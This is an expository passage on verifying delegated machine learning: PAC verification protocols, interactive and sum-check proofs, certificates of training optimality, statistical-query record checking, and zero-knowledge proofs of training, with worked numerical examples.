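Suppose that 12% of the data lie to the left of a point a and have label 1. Another 12% lie to the right of a point b and have label 0, where b is at a or to its right. If the threshold t is at a or to its right, the classifier outputs 0 to the left of a and errs on the first 12%. If t is to the left of a, the classifier outputs 1 to the right of b and errs on the second 12%. Every threshold therefore has a loss of at least 0.12, so a threshold with a loss of 0.15 is within 0.03 of the best.

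The certificate consists of the two numbers a and b. The client checks it by counting how many of her examples fall into each region, which takes on the order of log(1/δ)/η² examples for an accuracy of η.

On some data this certificate is exact. If the labels from left to right are 12% ones, 12% zeros and 76% ones, the threshold at 0 has a loss of exactly 0.12. On other data the certificate proves only half of opt. Suppose the inputs are uniform, the correct cut-off is 1/2, and noise flips each label with probability 12%. Then opt is 0.12, but only 6% of the data are ones to the left of 1/2, and 6% are zeros to the right. Moving a and b makes one region heavier and the other lighter, so the best certificate proves only that opt is at least 0.06. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the certificate always proves at least half of opt, so their protocol has α = 2. In the example, the client would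 accept a loss of up to 2 × 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.17.

### Many thresholds and many intervals

For a single threshold, the client could learn the classifier herself from about as many examples as the check requires. Delegation becomes worthwhile when the line has d segments, each with its own threshold. The certificate then lists two regions for each segment, with the claimed weight of each.

Estimating all 2d weights would take on the order of d examples. The client instead uses an identity tester, a statistical test that compares a sample with one fully specified distribution. When that distribution makes all regions equally likely, the test can count pairs of examples that fall into the same region. With 10,000 equally likely regions, 500 examples contain about 12 such pairs, and a clearly uneven distribution would produce more. The test needs on the order of √d examples, even though most regions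 are empty in the sample. Without a prover, distinguishing a low opt from a high one for this class takes about d/log d examples.

Mutreja and Shafer removed the factor of 2 with a protocol for unions of d intervals, a class whose members output 1 inside up to d intervals and 0 elsewhere. It works as follows:

1. The prover cuts the line into k = 12d/ε pieces that each contain the same number of its examples. It sends the client a table with the fraction of examples that fall into each piece with each label.
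2. The client uses an identity tester to check the table against her own examples, and rejects if they don't match.
3. She finds the best union of d intervals for the table by dynamic programming and outputs it.

The table is accurate enough because d intervals have only 2d endpoints. Any piece without an endpoint lies entirely inside or outside the intervals, so the table shows how many errors a classifier makes there. With d = 10 and ε = 0.05, there are 2,400 pieces, and the at most 20 that contain an endpoint hold at most 0.83% of the data. The table therefore gives nearly the right loss for every classifier in the class, and the client can find the best one without a separate certificate.

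The table compares the two protocols, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Class | Guarantee | Verifier's examples | Honest prover's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| d thresholds | 2·opt + ε | √d/ε⁶ | d³/ε⁴ |
| Unions of d intervals | opt + ε | √d/ε^2.5 | d²/ε⁴ |

Learning either class takes about d/ε² examples, so for large d the honest prover collects more data than an ordinary learner and the verifier collects less. Both parties run in polynomial time because finding the best classifier on a line is easy.

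### Why the verifier needs √d examples

The dependence on d in both protocols matches Mutreja and Shafer's lower bound of √d/ε², so it is the best possible. Their proof uses d equally likely inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and compares two cases:

- The labels are fair coin tosses, so opt is 1/2.
- A hidden member of the class agrees with each label with probability 1/2 + 4ε, so opt is 1/2 − 4ε.

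Suppose the verifier interacts with an honest prover whose data always come from the first case. Her decision and the loss of any classifier she accepts show which case her own data come from, as in the earlier test of a prover that already holds a network. Measuring that loss takes fewer than 3/ε² further examples. The prover can't have helped distinguish the cases, because it behaves the same way in both.

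So she must distinguish the cases using her own examples. Only inputs that appear more than once help, because the label of an input seen once looks like a fair coin toss in either case. A sample of m examples contains about m²/(2d) pairs with the same input, and the two labels agree with probability 1/2 in the first case and 1/2 + 32ε² in the second. Detecting this difference takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ pairs, so m must be on the order of √d/ε².

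The theorem shows how the requirement grows but is of little use for small classes. With the constants from the proof, the bound is (0.005√d − 3)/ε², which is positive only if d exceeds 360,000.

Goldwasser and colleagues construct classes for which √d examples are not enough, and a proper verifier needs about as many as a learner. In their hard cases, every correct label is 1, but each member of the class outputs 0 on half of the inputs. The best member is the one least likely to output 0 on an input drawn from the distribution, and the verifier must learn a lot about that distribution to identify it.

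### Why a table fails for 100 inputs

A provider might try to describe the distribution of 100-dimensional data in the same way. The cells would have to be small enough that those crossed by the boundary of any network in the class hold only a small share of the data. Suppose the data are uniform in a cube and the provider cuts each axis into r slices. A flat boundary perpendicular to one axis passes through one slice, which holds 1/r of the data. Keeping that share to about 0.83%, as in the interval example, requires r = 120 and therefore 120^100, or about 10^208, cells. An identity tester would need roughly the square root of that number, or about 10^104 examples.

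A random sample large enough for empirical risk minimization (ERM) is a much shorter description, and the client can draw it herself. Dynamic programming finds the classifier that best fits the sample when the data lie on a line, but for neural networks, finding the best fit is the hard training problem.

### Why a short written proof is unlikely

A network that makes few errors on a list of examples is a short proof that low loss is possible on that list. A proof that no network does well must rule out every network. This is sometimes easy, because counting contradictory pairs (the same input with both labels) gives a lower bound on the loss for any class. But inputs with 100 precise measurements each rarely repeat exactly.

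There is probably no short proof, in general, that no better network exists. Blum and Rivest showed that deciding whether a three-node network fits a list of examples is NP-complete. If there were a short proof for every list that no such network fits, every "no" answer to every problem in NP would have a short proof too. NP would then equal coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs, and most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ.

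A less precise certificate doesn't avoid the problem. In the hard cases behind Ghoshal and Saket's theorem, some network with 20 hidden ReLUs fits 99% of the data if the answer to the original NP-complete problem is "yes", and none fits more than 51% if it is "no". A short proof that every network errs on at least 2% of the data would prove the answer is "no", so even this weak statement should lack a short proof in general.

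### How interaction can replace a long proof

An interactive proof can establish the same claim with short messages. Suppose a network's weights are written in b bits. Let g(w) be 1 if the network with weights w makes fewer than j errors on the sample, and 0 otherwise. The sum of g over all 2^b settings of the weights is 0 exactly when no network makes fewer than j errors.

The sum-check protocol, a standard tool in complexity theory, can verify such a sum. It first rewrites g as a polynomial, for example by replacing "x and y" with x·y and "not x" with 1 − x. Extra variables may be needed for intermediate steps of the calculation. The parties do all arithmetic modulo a large prime p and proceed as follows:

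1. The prover replaces the first variable by X, adds up the polynomial over all 0–1 values of the other variables, and sends the result, a polynomial s(X).
2. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) equals the claimed total. She then picks a random number r and asks the prover to justify the value s(r) in the same way.
3. After one round for each variable, every variable has a random value. The verifier evaluates the original polynomial at these values herself and compares the result with the prover's last claim.

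For example, let g = w₁·w₂. The true total is 1, because g is 1 only when both bits are 1. A dishonest prover claims that the total is 0. The correct first-round polynomial is X, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, so the prover must send one whose values add up to 0, such as 1 − 2X. These two polynomials agree at only one value modulo p. Unless the verifier picks that value, the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round, and the verifier's final evaluation can expose it.

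Two different polynomials of degree D agree at no more than D values, so a dishonest prover's lie goes undetected in any one round with probability at most D/p. With a million variables, a degree of 1,000 and a prime p near 2 × 10^18, the prover's chance of fooling the verifier across all rounds is below one in a billion. The verifier's work grows polynomially with the number of variables, but the honest prover must add up exponentially many terms.

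The theorem IP = PSPACE, which Gur and colleagues cite as an example of the power of interaction, implies that interactive proofs can establish any fact that a computer can determine with a polynomial amount of memory. One such fact is that no other network does better on a given sample, because a computer can check this by trying the networks one at a time and reusing the same memory.

### Delegating the exhaustive search

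Gur and colleagues have a protocol that delegates this search to a prover with unlimited time. In the simpler version, described at the start, the verifier supplies a fully labelled sample. A second version needs far fewer labels because it adds the hidden-label check from query delegation. It makes the same assumptions, that labels are fixed and unlabelled inputs are easy to obtain.

For the provider's class, suppose each of the 2,041 weights has 8 bits instead of 32. A network then takes 16,328 bits to write down, and there are 2^16,328 networks. With ε = δ = 0.05, the protocol works like this:

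1. The client draws about 36 million inputs, enough for the empirical loss of every network to be within ε/4 of its true loss. She knows the labels of 591 of them. She shuffles the inputs and sends them all without labels.
2. The provider labels every input. It also sends a network and claims that no other network has an empirical loss more than ε/4 lower on these labels.
3. The client rejects if any of the 591 known labels differ. This exposes a provider that falsifies more than ε/8 of the labels, or 0.625%, with probability above 97.5%.
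4. The two parties run Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's delegation protocol to check the provider's claim about the other networks.
5. If the check succeeds, the client accepts the network.

The accepted network is still near-optimal if at most an ε/8 fraction of the labels are wrong. Those labels change each network's empirical loss by at most ε/8, so they change the difference between two networks' losses by at most ε/4. The claim allows another ε/4, so the accepted network's loss on the correctly labelled sample is within ε/2 of the best. The difference between the sample and the distribution can add another ε/2, so the network's loss on the distribution is at most opt + ε.

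As in the simpler version, step 4 concerns a circuit that carries out the exhaustive search. The circuit is enormous, but its depth is only polynomial in 16,328 and the logarithm of the sample size, because it can run all the networks in parallel. The delegation protocol works back from the circuit's output to its input one layer at a time, using a sum-check for each layer. The circuit's wiring follows a regular pattern, so the verifier never has to write the circuit out.

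The verifier's running time is therefore at most the size of the data multiplied by a polynomial in numbers such as 16,328. This is efficient in theory but could be slow in practice. If the polynomial were 16,328², she would need about 10^18 steps for 36 million inputs of 100 numbers each. The honest prover has to search 2^16,328 networks, or about 10^4,915. Reducing the weights from 32 bits to 8 makes the verifier's work easier, but the prover's search remains impossible.

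The same protocol can be practical for a small class. An honest prover could search all 3-juntas on 100 input bits, since there are about 41 million ways to choose three bits and a function of them. Gur and colleagues' result for juntas holds for arbitrary input distributions in this setting, while their query-based protocol requires uniform inputs.

### Why 591 labels can be enough

The number of labels, 591, depends only on ε and δ. This is consistent with the √d bound because the two results make different assumptions about labels. In the protocol, a fixed function determines the labels, so any disagreement with the client's labels exposes a false answer. The hard cases for the lower bound have random labels, so two honest parties can receive different labels for the same input.

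Fixed labels would also make those hard cases easy. The class can label the d inputs in every possible way, so if each input had one fixed label, some member would match every label and opt would be 0. The verifier would not need to distinguish an opt of 1/2 from one slightly below it.

If the client's labels are noisy, she can use the version in which she supplies the whole labelled sample. Its analysis requires only that empirical losses be close to true losses, which also holds when labels are random. But this version needs on the order of d/ε² labelled examples, as many as learning does, so the proof reduces her computation but not the amount of data she needs.

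### Convex programs as certificates of training loss

A provider could instead try to prove that its network is optimal on a fixed training set. Pilanci and Ergen's *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (2020) shows how to do this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs by rewriting training as a convex optimization problem. The formulation applies to sufficiently wide networks trained with a penalty on large weights.

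The construction lists every activation pattern, meaning every set of training points on which a single ReLU can be active. For a fixed pattern, the ReLU's outputs are linear in its weights. The convex problem has separate weight vectors for each pattern, with linear constraints that keep each vector consistent with its pattern. The squared error is convex in these vectors, and the penalty becomes the sum of their lengths.

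The size of the problem depends on the number of patterns. If the ReLUs have no constant terms, m training points with n inputs have at most

2·[C(m − 1, 0) + C(m − 1, 1) + … + C(m − 1, n − 1)]

patterns, where C(a, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from a. For 1,000 points this gives 2,000 patterns with two inputs, about a million with three, and about 10^139 with 100. The method therefore takes polynomial time in the number of training points when the number of inputs is fixed, but it is useless for the provider's data.

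*Implicit Convex Regularizers of CNN Architectures* (2020) extends the approach to convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter to many patches of an image. It claims polynomial time in all problem parameters. The filter size takes the place of the number of inputs. A 3 × 3 filter has only nine weights, but the formula still allows about 5 × 10^35 patterns for 1,000 images with 100 patches each.

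### A short certificate that is hard to check

Convex problems have dual certificates, which prove that no solution can have an objective below a certain value. Here the certificate is surprisingly short. Let the objective be half the total squared error plus a penalty. For each ReLU, the penalty is β times the length of its weight vector times the absolute value of its output weight. The prover sends one number λⱼ for each training example (xⱼ, yⱼ). Suppose that for every vector u of length 1,

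|λ₁[x₁·u]₊ + … + λₘ[xₘ·u]₊| ≤ β.

Then no network, however wide, has an objective below the sum of λⱼyⱼ − λⱼ²/2 over all examples.

Let f be a network and z = y − f(x) its error on one example. Since (z − λ)² is never negative, z²/2 is at least λz − λ²/2. Summing over all examples shows that half the squared error is at least the claimed bound minus the sum of λⱼf(xⱼ). The condition on u ensures that this sum is no larger than the penalty, so the full objective is at least the claimed bound.

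For example, take the inputs 1 and 2 with labels 1 and 0, and let β = 0.1. The network 0.18·[x]₊ has errors of 0.82 and −0.36, so half its squared error is 0.401. Its penalty is 0.018, for a total of 0.419. The prover sends the errors as the certificate, with λ₁ = 0.82 and λ₂ = −0.36. The only directions are u = 1 and u = −1. The left side of the condition is 0.82 − 0.72 = 0.10 for u = 1 and 0 for u = −1. Neither exceeds β, so the certificate is valid. Its bound is 0.82 − 0.401 = 0.419, which equals the network's total, so the network is optimal.

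With 100 inputs, the certificate still has only one number per example, but the verifier has to check the condition in every direction. That check resembles fitting a single ReLU to arbitrary labels, which is NP-hard in general. To count as a short proof, the certificate must therefore be quick to check as well as short.

The bound also holds for networks of every width, including those with 20 ReLUs. For a network that small it may be far too low, because a wide network can fit almost any training set and only the penalty keeps its objective above zero.

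### Branch and bound on tiny networks

Branch and bound can handle a fixed number of neurons. The method decides step by step which hidden neurons are active on which training points. For each partial set of decisions, it solves an easier problem with some constraints removed, which gives a lower bound on the error of every network consistent with those decisions. If this bound is no lower than the error of the best network found so far, the method discards the branch.

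The finished search is a certificate, and a verifier can check it by confirming the bound for each discarded branch. Its length depends on the number of branches. The earlier 11-point example with two hidden neurons has 22 on-or-off decisions, so it has at most 2^22 (about 4 million) combinations. With 20 neurons and 1,000 points, there are 20,000 decisions and up to 2^20,000 combinations. Geometry excludes many of these, and good bounds exclude more. But if NP and coNP differ, the certificate must be too long to write down on some training sets, however good the bounds are.

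### From the training set to new data

A certificate for a training set is evidence about opt only if the training set comes from the client's distribution. A dishonest provider that chose the data could include every input twice with opposite labels. Every classifier would then err on half of the examples, so the provider could give a valid proof that no classifier beats a worthless network on that set. The client must therefore draw the examples herself or, if the labels are fixed, hide examples whose labels she knows among the others, as in Gur and colleagues' protocol.

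If the verifier draws the data herself, a lower bound on the sample carries over to the distribution with few examples. The best network for the distribution does not depend on her sample, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it. With 18,445 examples, its loss on the sample exceeds its true loss by 0.01 or more with probability at most 2.5%. A proof that every network errs on at least 12% of these examples would therefore show, with 97.5% confidence, that opt, the best network's true loss, is at least 0.11.

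However, such a proof may not exist even if opt is 0.12, because some networks fit a small sample much better than they fit the distribution. With 100 inputs, a single halfspace can fit any labels on 101 points in general position, so the lowest training loss is 0 and no certificate can prove a lower bound above 0. To keep the lowest training loss close to opt for every distribution, the sample again needs on the order of d/ε² points.

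The measure of error also matters. A network that outputs 0.6 for every label of 1 and 0.4 for every label of 0 has a mean squared error of 0.16, but with a threshold at 1/2 it classifies every example correctly. A convex certificate can therefore prove that the squared error must be large without showing that any network misclassifies an example.

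## Judging the result against a named training algorithm

Matching the best network in the class looks infeasible for 100 inputs and arbitrary data, so Mutreja and Shafer use a different benchmark. In their version of PAC verification, the two parties name a training algorithm A, and the client's classifier must be nearly as good as what A produces on average.

### Competing with the average run

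Let L(A) be the loss of A's output, averaged over A's random choices and the random data it uses. The completeness and soundness conditions stay the same, except that the limit on the classifier's loss is L(A) + ε instead of opt + ε.

The original definition corresponds to the case where A is an agnostic learner. The new definition also covers tasks without labels, because the loss can be any score between 0 and 1 that depends on the output and the distribution.

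In the running example, the provider's network has a loss of 15%. Suppose gradient descent averages 14% on the client's data, while the best network reaches 3%. With ε = 0.05, the limit under the original definition is 8%, so the client must reject the provider's network. With gradient descent as the benchmark, the limit is 19%, so she may accept it.

The benchmark is an average because single runs vary. Suppose half of all runs end with a loss of 5% and half with 25%, depending on the initial weights and the training sample. The expected loss is then 15%, which depends only on the algorithm and the distribution. Mutreja and Shafer also considered requiring the classifier to match one particular run, but the verifier can't know whether that run ended at 5% or 25%, because she is supposed to need less data than A does and can't see the data that the run used.

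An honest prover may therefore need to train several times and keep the best network, since a run that ends at 25% in this example exceeds the 20% limit. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so by Markov's inequality at least about a fraction ε/2 of runs have a loss below L(A) + ε/2. On the order of log(1/δ)/ε runs are then enough, and the prover's search takes only that many times as much computation as running A.

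Running the prover and verifier as one program still gives a learning algorithm, but its loss only has to be close to L(A). Repeated runs of A already achieve this, and L(A) is high on hard data, so the theorems on the hardness of reaching opt + ε or α·opt + ε don't rule out such a protocol.

### Matching a greedy algorithm on each graph

Mutreja and Shafer illustrate the new benchmark with a graph problem. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. Finding the smallest one is NP-hard, but a simple greedy algorithm finds one at most twice that size. It goes through the edges in a fixed order, picks each edge that shares no vertex with those already picked, and outputs both ends of every picked edge. The bound holds because the picked edges share no vertices, so any cover must include a different vertex for each of them.

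The verifier knows the number of vertices, n, but sees only randomly drawn edges. The loss of a set of vertices is its size divided by n if it covers at least 99% of the edges, and 1 otherwise. If no vertex has more than a fixed number of edges, the protocol is as follows:

1. The prover sends a list of all the edges.
2. The verifier uses an identity tester to check the list against about √n/ε² random edges.
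3. She runs the greedy algorithm on the list and outputs the result.

A few mistakes in the list have little effect, because adding or removing one edge changes the size of the greedy cover by at most two. Without a prover, the verifier would need on the order of n random edges even to get within twice the minimum. The honest prover collects data but does not have to solve the NP-hard problem.

Suppose 1,000 vertices form 250 separate paths of four vertices each. The two middle vertices of each path cover all its edges, so the minimum cover has 500 vertices, for a loss of 0.5. The greedy algorithm finds this minimum if the middle edge of each path comes first in the order. If an outer edge comes first in every path, the algorithm picks both outer edges and outputs all 1,000 vertices, for a loss of 1.

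A guarantee of twice the minimum would let the verifier accept all 1,000 vertices in both cases. If the greedy algorithm is the benchmark, the limit in the first case is 0.5 + ε, so the verifier benefits whenever the algorithm does better than its worst-case guarantee.

### Dividing the data into cells

Mutreja and Shafer also have a protocol for statistical query algorithms, which use data only through approximate averages. Here a query is a yes-or-no question about an example, and the algorithm needs an estimate, accurate to within τ, of the fraction of the population for which the answer is yes. It issues queries in batches, and each batch may depend on earlier answers. The protocol handles each batch in four steps.

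1. The verifier runs A until it issues a batch. She then divides all possible examples into cells, so that two examples are in the same cell if they give the same answer to every query in the batch.
2. She sends the cells to the prover, which uses its own data to estimate the share of the population in each one.
3. She checks these shares against her own examples with an identity tester and rejects if they are too inaccurate.
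4. For each query, she adds up the shares of the cells where the answer is yes. She gives the totals to A and continues the run.

When A finishes, the verifier has one candidate classifier, which may be worse than average. She therefore repeats the whole procedure 8·ln(4/δ)/ε times, which is 702 times when ε = δ = 0.05. She then tests all the candidates on fresh examples and outputs the best.

The number of examples needed depends on the partition size s, the largest number of cells that any batch creates. Apart from logarithmic factors, the verifier needs about √s/τ² + 1/ε² examples and the honest prover about s³/τ². The method works well when many queries share a few cells. Suppose an investor must choose 5,000 of 10,000 items and loses if an item drawn at random is not among them. There are more than 10^3,000 possible choices, each with its own query, but only 10,000 cells. With a prover,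 the investor needs on the order of 100/τ² examples instead of 10,000/τ².

Because answers only have to be within τ of the truth, the expected loss of A depends on which permissible answers it gets. Mutreja and Shafer describe an extreme case in which A asks a question whose answer is no for every example, so the true fraction of yes answers is 0. A instead receives a number slightly above 0, but within τ of it, whose digits encode the best classifier. This answer is permissible, so A would appear to solve almost any problem with one query. To exclude such cases, their theorem compares the verifier's output with the result of running A on essentially the least favourable permissible answers.

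### Too many cells for gradient descent

Gradient descent can run as a statistical query algorithm that queries one average per weight at each step. These are averages of real numbers, not of yes-or-no answers, but even one yes-or-no query per average can create too many cells.

For example, 40 queries might each test which side of a hyperplane an input lies on. In a space with 100 dimensions, 40 hyperplanes in general position create 2^40 cells, so s is about 10^12. At an accuracy of τ = 0.01, the term √s/τ² is then about 10^10 examples. For the honest prover, s³/τ² is about 10^40.

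If the 40 queries are fixed in advance, the verifier can ignore the cells and estimate each fraction directly. All 40 estimates are within 0.01 of the true fractions with 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality, if the number of examples m satisfies 80·exp(−2m × 0.01²) ≤ 0.05, which requires 36,889 examples.

The estimate of 10^10 shows that this protocol is poorly suited to gradient descent. But it covers only one method and one kind of batch, and other batches may create far fewer cells, so it doesn't show that verifying gradient descent must be resource-intensive. The direct check doesn't settle that question either, because gradient descent doesn't fix its queries in advance. Each gradient depends on the current weights, which depend on all the earlier answers.

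### Checking the record after training

Adaptive queries need more data because an algorithm that keeps reusing the same sample starts to fit that sample's random variation. Its later queries then have different averages on the sample than on the population. The best methods for answering k adaptive queries use roughly √k/τ² examples, and no method can do much better in general.

Checking the answers after training takes far fewer examples, because the list of queries is then fixed and a fresh sample of about log(k)/τ² examples is enough to check every answer. Mutreja and Shafer point this out in the 2026 version of their paper. Ngo and Kim discovered it independently and used it to construct the certificates in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*.

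For an algorithm that makes no random choices, the prover runs A, records every query and answer, and publishes the record together with the final classifier. The verifier then does two things:

1. She runs A herself, using the recorded answers instead of data. She rejects if A issues a query that is not in the record or ends with a different classifier.
2. She checks all the recorded answers against fresh examples of her own and rejects if any is too far off.

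If the provider trains its network for 1,000 steps, the record contains about two million averages, one for each of the 2,041 weights at each step. If the quantities being averaged lie between 0 and 1, the client needs about 91,000 examples to check every average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, only two and a half times as many as she would need for 40 averages. The honest prover only has to run the algorithm and write down the averages. Since the client uses her own examples, she will also notice if the provider trained on unrepresentative data, as long as the difference affects the recorded averages.

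This method has three limitations. First, it saves data but not computing time. Checking two million averages on 91,000 examples takes about 2 × 10^11 evaluations, as many as training on a sample of that size.

The verifier also tolerates small errors, which a dishonest prover can exploit. Suppose each step changes a weight by 0.1 times the gradient. A gradient error of 0.01 in the same direction at each of 1,000 steps then moves the weight by 1, unless later gradients correct it. A valid record therefore shows only that A could have produced this classifier from slightly inaccurate averages, and the classifier may be worse than A's usual output. Reducing the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 would take 10,000 times as many examples.

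The third limitation is on how many times a training run can draw new random numbers. If the prover could choose the initial weights, it could search for ones that lead to a bad network, so the certificate takes its random numbers from a public hash function. Ngo and Kim divide a run into "epochs", each of which starts with new random numbers. (In machine learning, an epoch usually means one pass through the training data.) An algorithm whose only random choice is its initial weights has one epoch. A dishonest prover can still try different records until the hash function gives it convenient numbers, and its advantage can grow exponentially with the number of epochs. Ngo and Kim's theorem therefore covers only a constant number of epochs.

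Stochastic gradient descent makes new random choices at every step, so it has a very large number of epochs. An interactive protocol can handle it with one exchange of messages per epoch, but 1,000 steps then take 1,000 exchanges. Mutreja and Shafer give networks trained this way as an example of what future protocols might cover.

The same kind of record cannot efficiently establish a guarantee relative to opt. Ngo and Kim prove that a protocol of their type that verifies a class of VC dimension d to within ε, using answers accurate to about ε, needs at least 2^Ω(√d) queries. The verifier can check the answers to k queries with about log(k)/ε² examples. But verifying the class takes Ω(√d/ε²) examples, so log(k) must be Ω(√d). When the benchmark is a named algorithm, k is just the number of queries the algorithm makes.

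### Proving that the training program ran correctly

Cryptographers have also developed zero-knowledge proofs of training, which let a company prove that it trained a model as claimed without revealing the model or the data. The company first publishes commitments, cryptographic values that fix the training data and weights but keep them secret. It then proves that running a stated algorithm on the committed data produces the committed weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that proving training is much harder than proving a single use of a model, because training is long, often involves randomness, and has steps that each depend on the one before.

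*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compiles the proving overhead of several earlier systems, including zkPoT, ZKAudit and Kaizen. *zkDL* (2023) reports a much lower overhead per training step for a network about as large as Kaizen's. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers much larger language models but proves only fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices called adapters.

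| System | What the proof covers | Largest model reported | Time to create the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | A whole training run | Logistic regression, about 1,000 weights | 10 minutes, plus an hour for the commitments | 30 seconds |
| ZKAudit | One training step | MobileNet v2, 3.5 million weights | 328 seconds | 6 milliseconds |
| Kaizen | One training step | VGG-11, 10.1 million weights | 882 seconds | 130 milliseconds |
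| *zkDL* | One training step on 64 examples | Eight-layer network, 10 million weights | Under 1 second | – |
| *VeriLoRA* | One step of adapter training on one example | OPT-13B, 13 billion weights | 249 seconds | 3.7 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | The loss of a finished model | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds, estimated from separate parts | Under half a second |

The figures come from different models and hardware, so they are only roughly comparable. At Kaizen's speed, proving 1,000 training steps would take about ten days. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step of adapter training, depending on adapter size. At 17 seconds each, 10,000 steps would take about two days. Proving is slow, but the time grows in proportion to the number of steps, so an honest prover with enough compute for the training might also have enough for the proof. The provider's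 network has only 2,041 weights, so proving time is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

A more serious problem is that these proofs, like those for other delegated computation, guarantee neither the data nor the quality of the network. ZKAudit lets auditors request further calculations after the training proof, which an auditor might use to compare the training data with the client's.

Liang and colleagues leave out training. In their protocol, the company commits to its weights, an auditor then chooses test sequences, and the company proves the committed model's loss on them. Because the auditor chooses after the commitment, the company can't adapt the model to the sequences. In the running example, such a proof would confirm the loss of 15%, which the client can already measure because she has the network. The proof is more useful when a company keeps its weights secret.

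Proofs of correct execution could also reduce the client's work in checking a training record. The provider would prove that the record follows from algorithm A, so the client would not have to run A herself. She would still need fresh examples to check the averages, though she could delegate much of that calculation too.

### Who bears the risk of a poor result

Goldwasser and colleagues want the guarantee to hold "regardless of whether any specific algorithm was executed as promised", so a network stuck in a poor local minimum fails their test. Mutreja and Shafer answer that many popular algorithms have no provable guarantee but tend to work well in practice, and that people may still want to have someone they don't trust run them.

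The original definition suits a client who cares only about the final classifier. She needs to know nothing about training, and the provider bears the risk that it goes badly. But if the cryptographic assumptions are correct, no efficient provider can meet this definition for neural networks on arbitrary data. A client who insists on it may have to reject honest providers as well as dishonest ones.

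With a named algorithm, an honest provider can keep its promise, but the client bears the risk that the algorithm does badly on her data. She therefore needs other evidence that the algorithm is good, such as its results on similar problems.

The difference between the two definitions matters only when no efficient agnostic learner is available. For halfspaces with Gaussian inputs and a fixed ε, the client can name polynomial regression as the benchmark. Its expected loss is provably close to opt, so she gets nearly the same guarantee under either one.

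### Benchmarks that guarantee nothing

If the benchmark is bad enough, almost any classifier meets it. Suppose A picks random weights, never changes them, and has an expected loss of 50%. With ε = 0.05, the limit is 55%, which a classifier can meet by always giving the more common label. No client would knowingly agree to this benchmark, but gradient descent with tiny steps or very few of them can be almost as bad. If the provider chose a version with an average loss of 45%, it could truthfully prove that its network with 15% loss does better, and the client would learn almost nothing.

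A sensible algorithm can also set too low a standard on some data. On the encrypted data from the earlier example, every efficient algorithm without the private key has an expected loss of about 50%, so a useless classifier can meet the guarantee even though a nearly perfect network exists.

The client can reduce this risk by naming the algorithm herself before the provider starts training. She can also choose a more demanding one. In the earlier example, half of all runs end at 5% and half at 25%, so the expected loss of a single run is 15%. Suppose she instead names the procedure "train ten times and keep the network that does best on fresh data". All ten runs end at 25% with probability 1/1,024, so the expected loss is about 5% if the fresh data are enough to reliably identify the better networks. With ε = 0.05, the limit falls from 20% to about 10%, and an honest provider has to carry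 out at least ten training runs instead of one or a few.

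## Judging whether gradient descent can serve as the honest prover

If the benchmark is gradient descent, an honest provider can meet it by training a few times. To meet the original definition, gradient descent would have to come within ε of the best network in the class. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient algorithm, including gradient descent, can do this on all data. But gradient descent might do so on the data that clients have.

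### The case that the theorems do not matter in practice

The hardness proofs use artificial data sets that encode set-splitting puzzles, hide a secret direction or consist of encrypted bits. In practice, engineers train networks with billions of weights every day, and many of these networks work very well on new data. A protocol designer could therefore stop promising to handle arbitrary data and instead assume that gradient descent succeeds on natural data.

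An influential experiment seemed to support this view. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR10, a standard set of 50,000 training photographs in ten categories, with a random one, so that there was no pattern linking images to labels. They then trained several networks by stochastic gradient descent without adjusting any settings. An Inception network with 1.6 million weights fitted all the random labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with the correct ones. On ImageNet, which has about a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95% of the random labels.

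Theorists soon proved that this happens in general for very wide networks. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman et al., 2022) cites several such theorems from 2018 and 2019. A very wide network has so many weights that tiny changes to each can fit the training labels. While the weights stay close to their starting values, the network's output is almost a linear function of the changes. The squared error is then almost convex, so gradient descent can reach zero training error without getting stuck.

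Neither result contradicts the NP-hardness of training, because these networks are large enough to memorize their data.

### Why zero training loss is not enough

An honest prover has to do well on fresh examples, and Zhang and colleagues found that training loss is a poor predictor of how well a network does on them. The table gives some of their results on CIFAR10, all for networks trained without a penalty on large weights.

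| Network | Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, trained on randomly cropped images | Correct | 100% | 89% |
| Inception | Correct | 100% | 86% |
| AlexNet | Correct | 100% | 76% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 neurons | Correct | 100% | 52% |
| Inception | Random | 100% | 10% |

All five networks fit their training data perfectly, but their loss on new images ranges from 11% to 90%. The network with 90% loss is optimal, because nobody can predict random labels in ten categories correctly more than 10% of the time. The network with 48% loss may be close to the best of its architecture or far from it, and we can't tell which from its training loss of zero.

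Training loss reliably estimates opt only if the sample has on the order of d/ε² examples, where d is the VC dimension. If the network can fit random labels, the sample is much smaller than that. A network with more weights than training examples is easy to train, but its training loss does not indicate opt. The provider can make the training loss informative by training its 2,041 weights on millions of examples, but then the theorems about the hardness of training apply.

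Researchers still don't fully understand why networks that could memorize their data often do well on new examples, which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses as "the generalization puzzle". These networks can fit random labels, which a simple class of functions could not do, so the classical explanation that training effectively chooses from such a class fails. Good test results therefore depend on the particular data and architecture, and a provider can't derive a general guarantee from them.

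### Where gradient descent runs out of time

Researchers can use sparse parities to measure how gradient descent slows down. Each input is a random string of n bits, and its label is the parity of k of those bits. Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network on parities of 2, 3 or 4 bits out of 10, 20 or 30. For every combination of network, batch size, loss function and type of starting weights, they found a learning rate at which at least 5 of 25 runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps.

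This is a success, but on small problems. There are only 27,405 ways to choose four bits out of 30, so a computer could try them all. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, in line with the lower bounds for statistical query algorithms.

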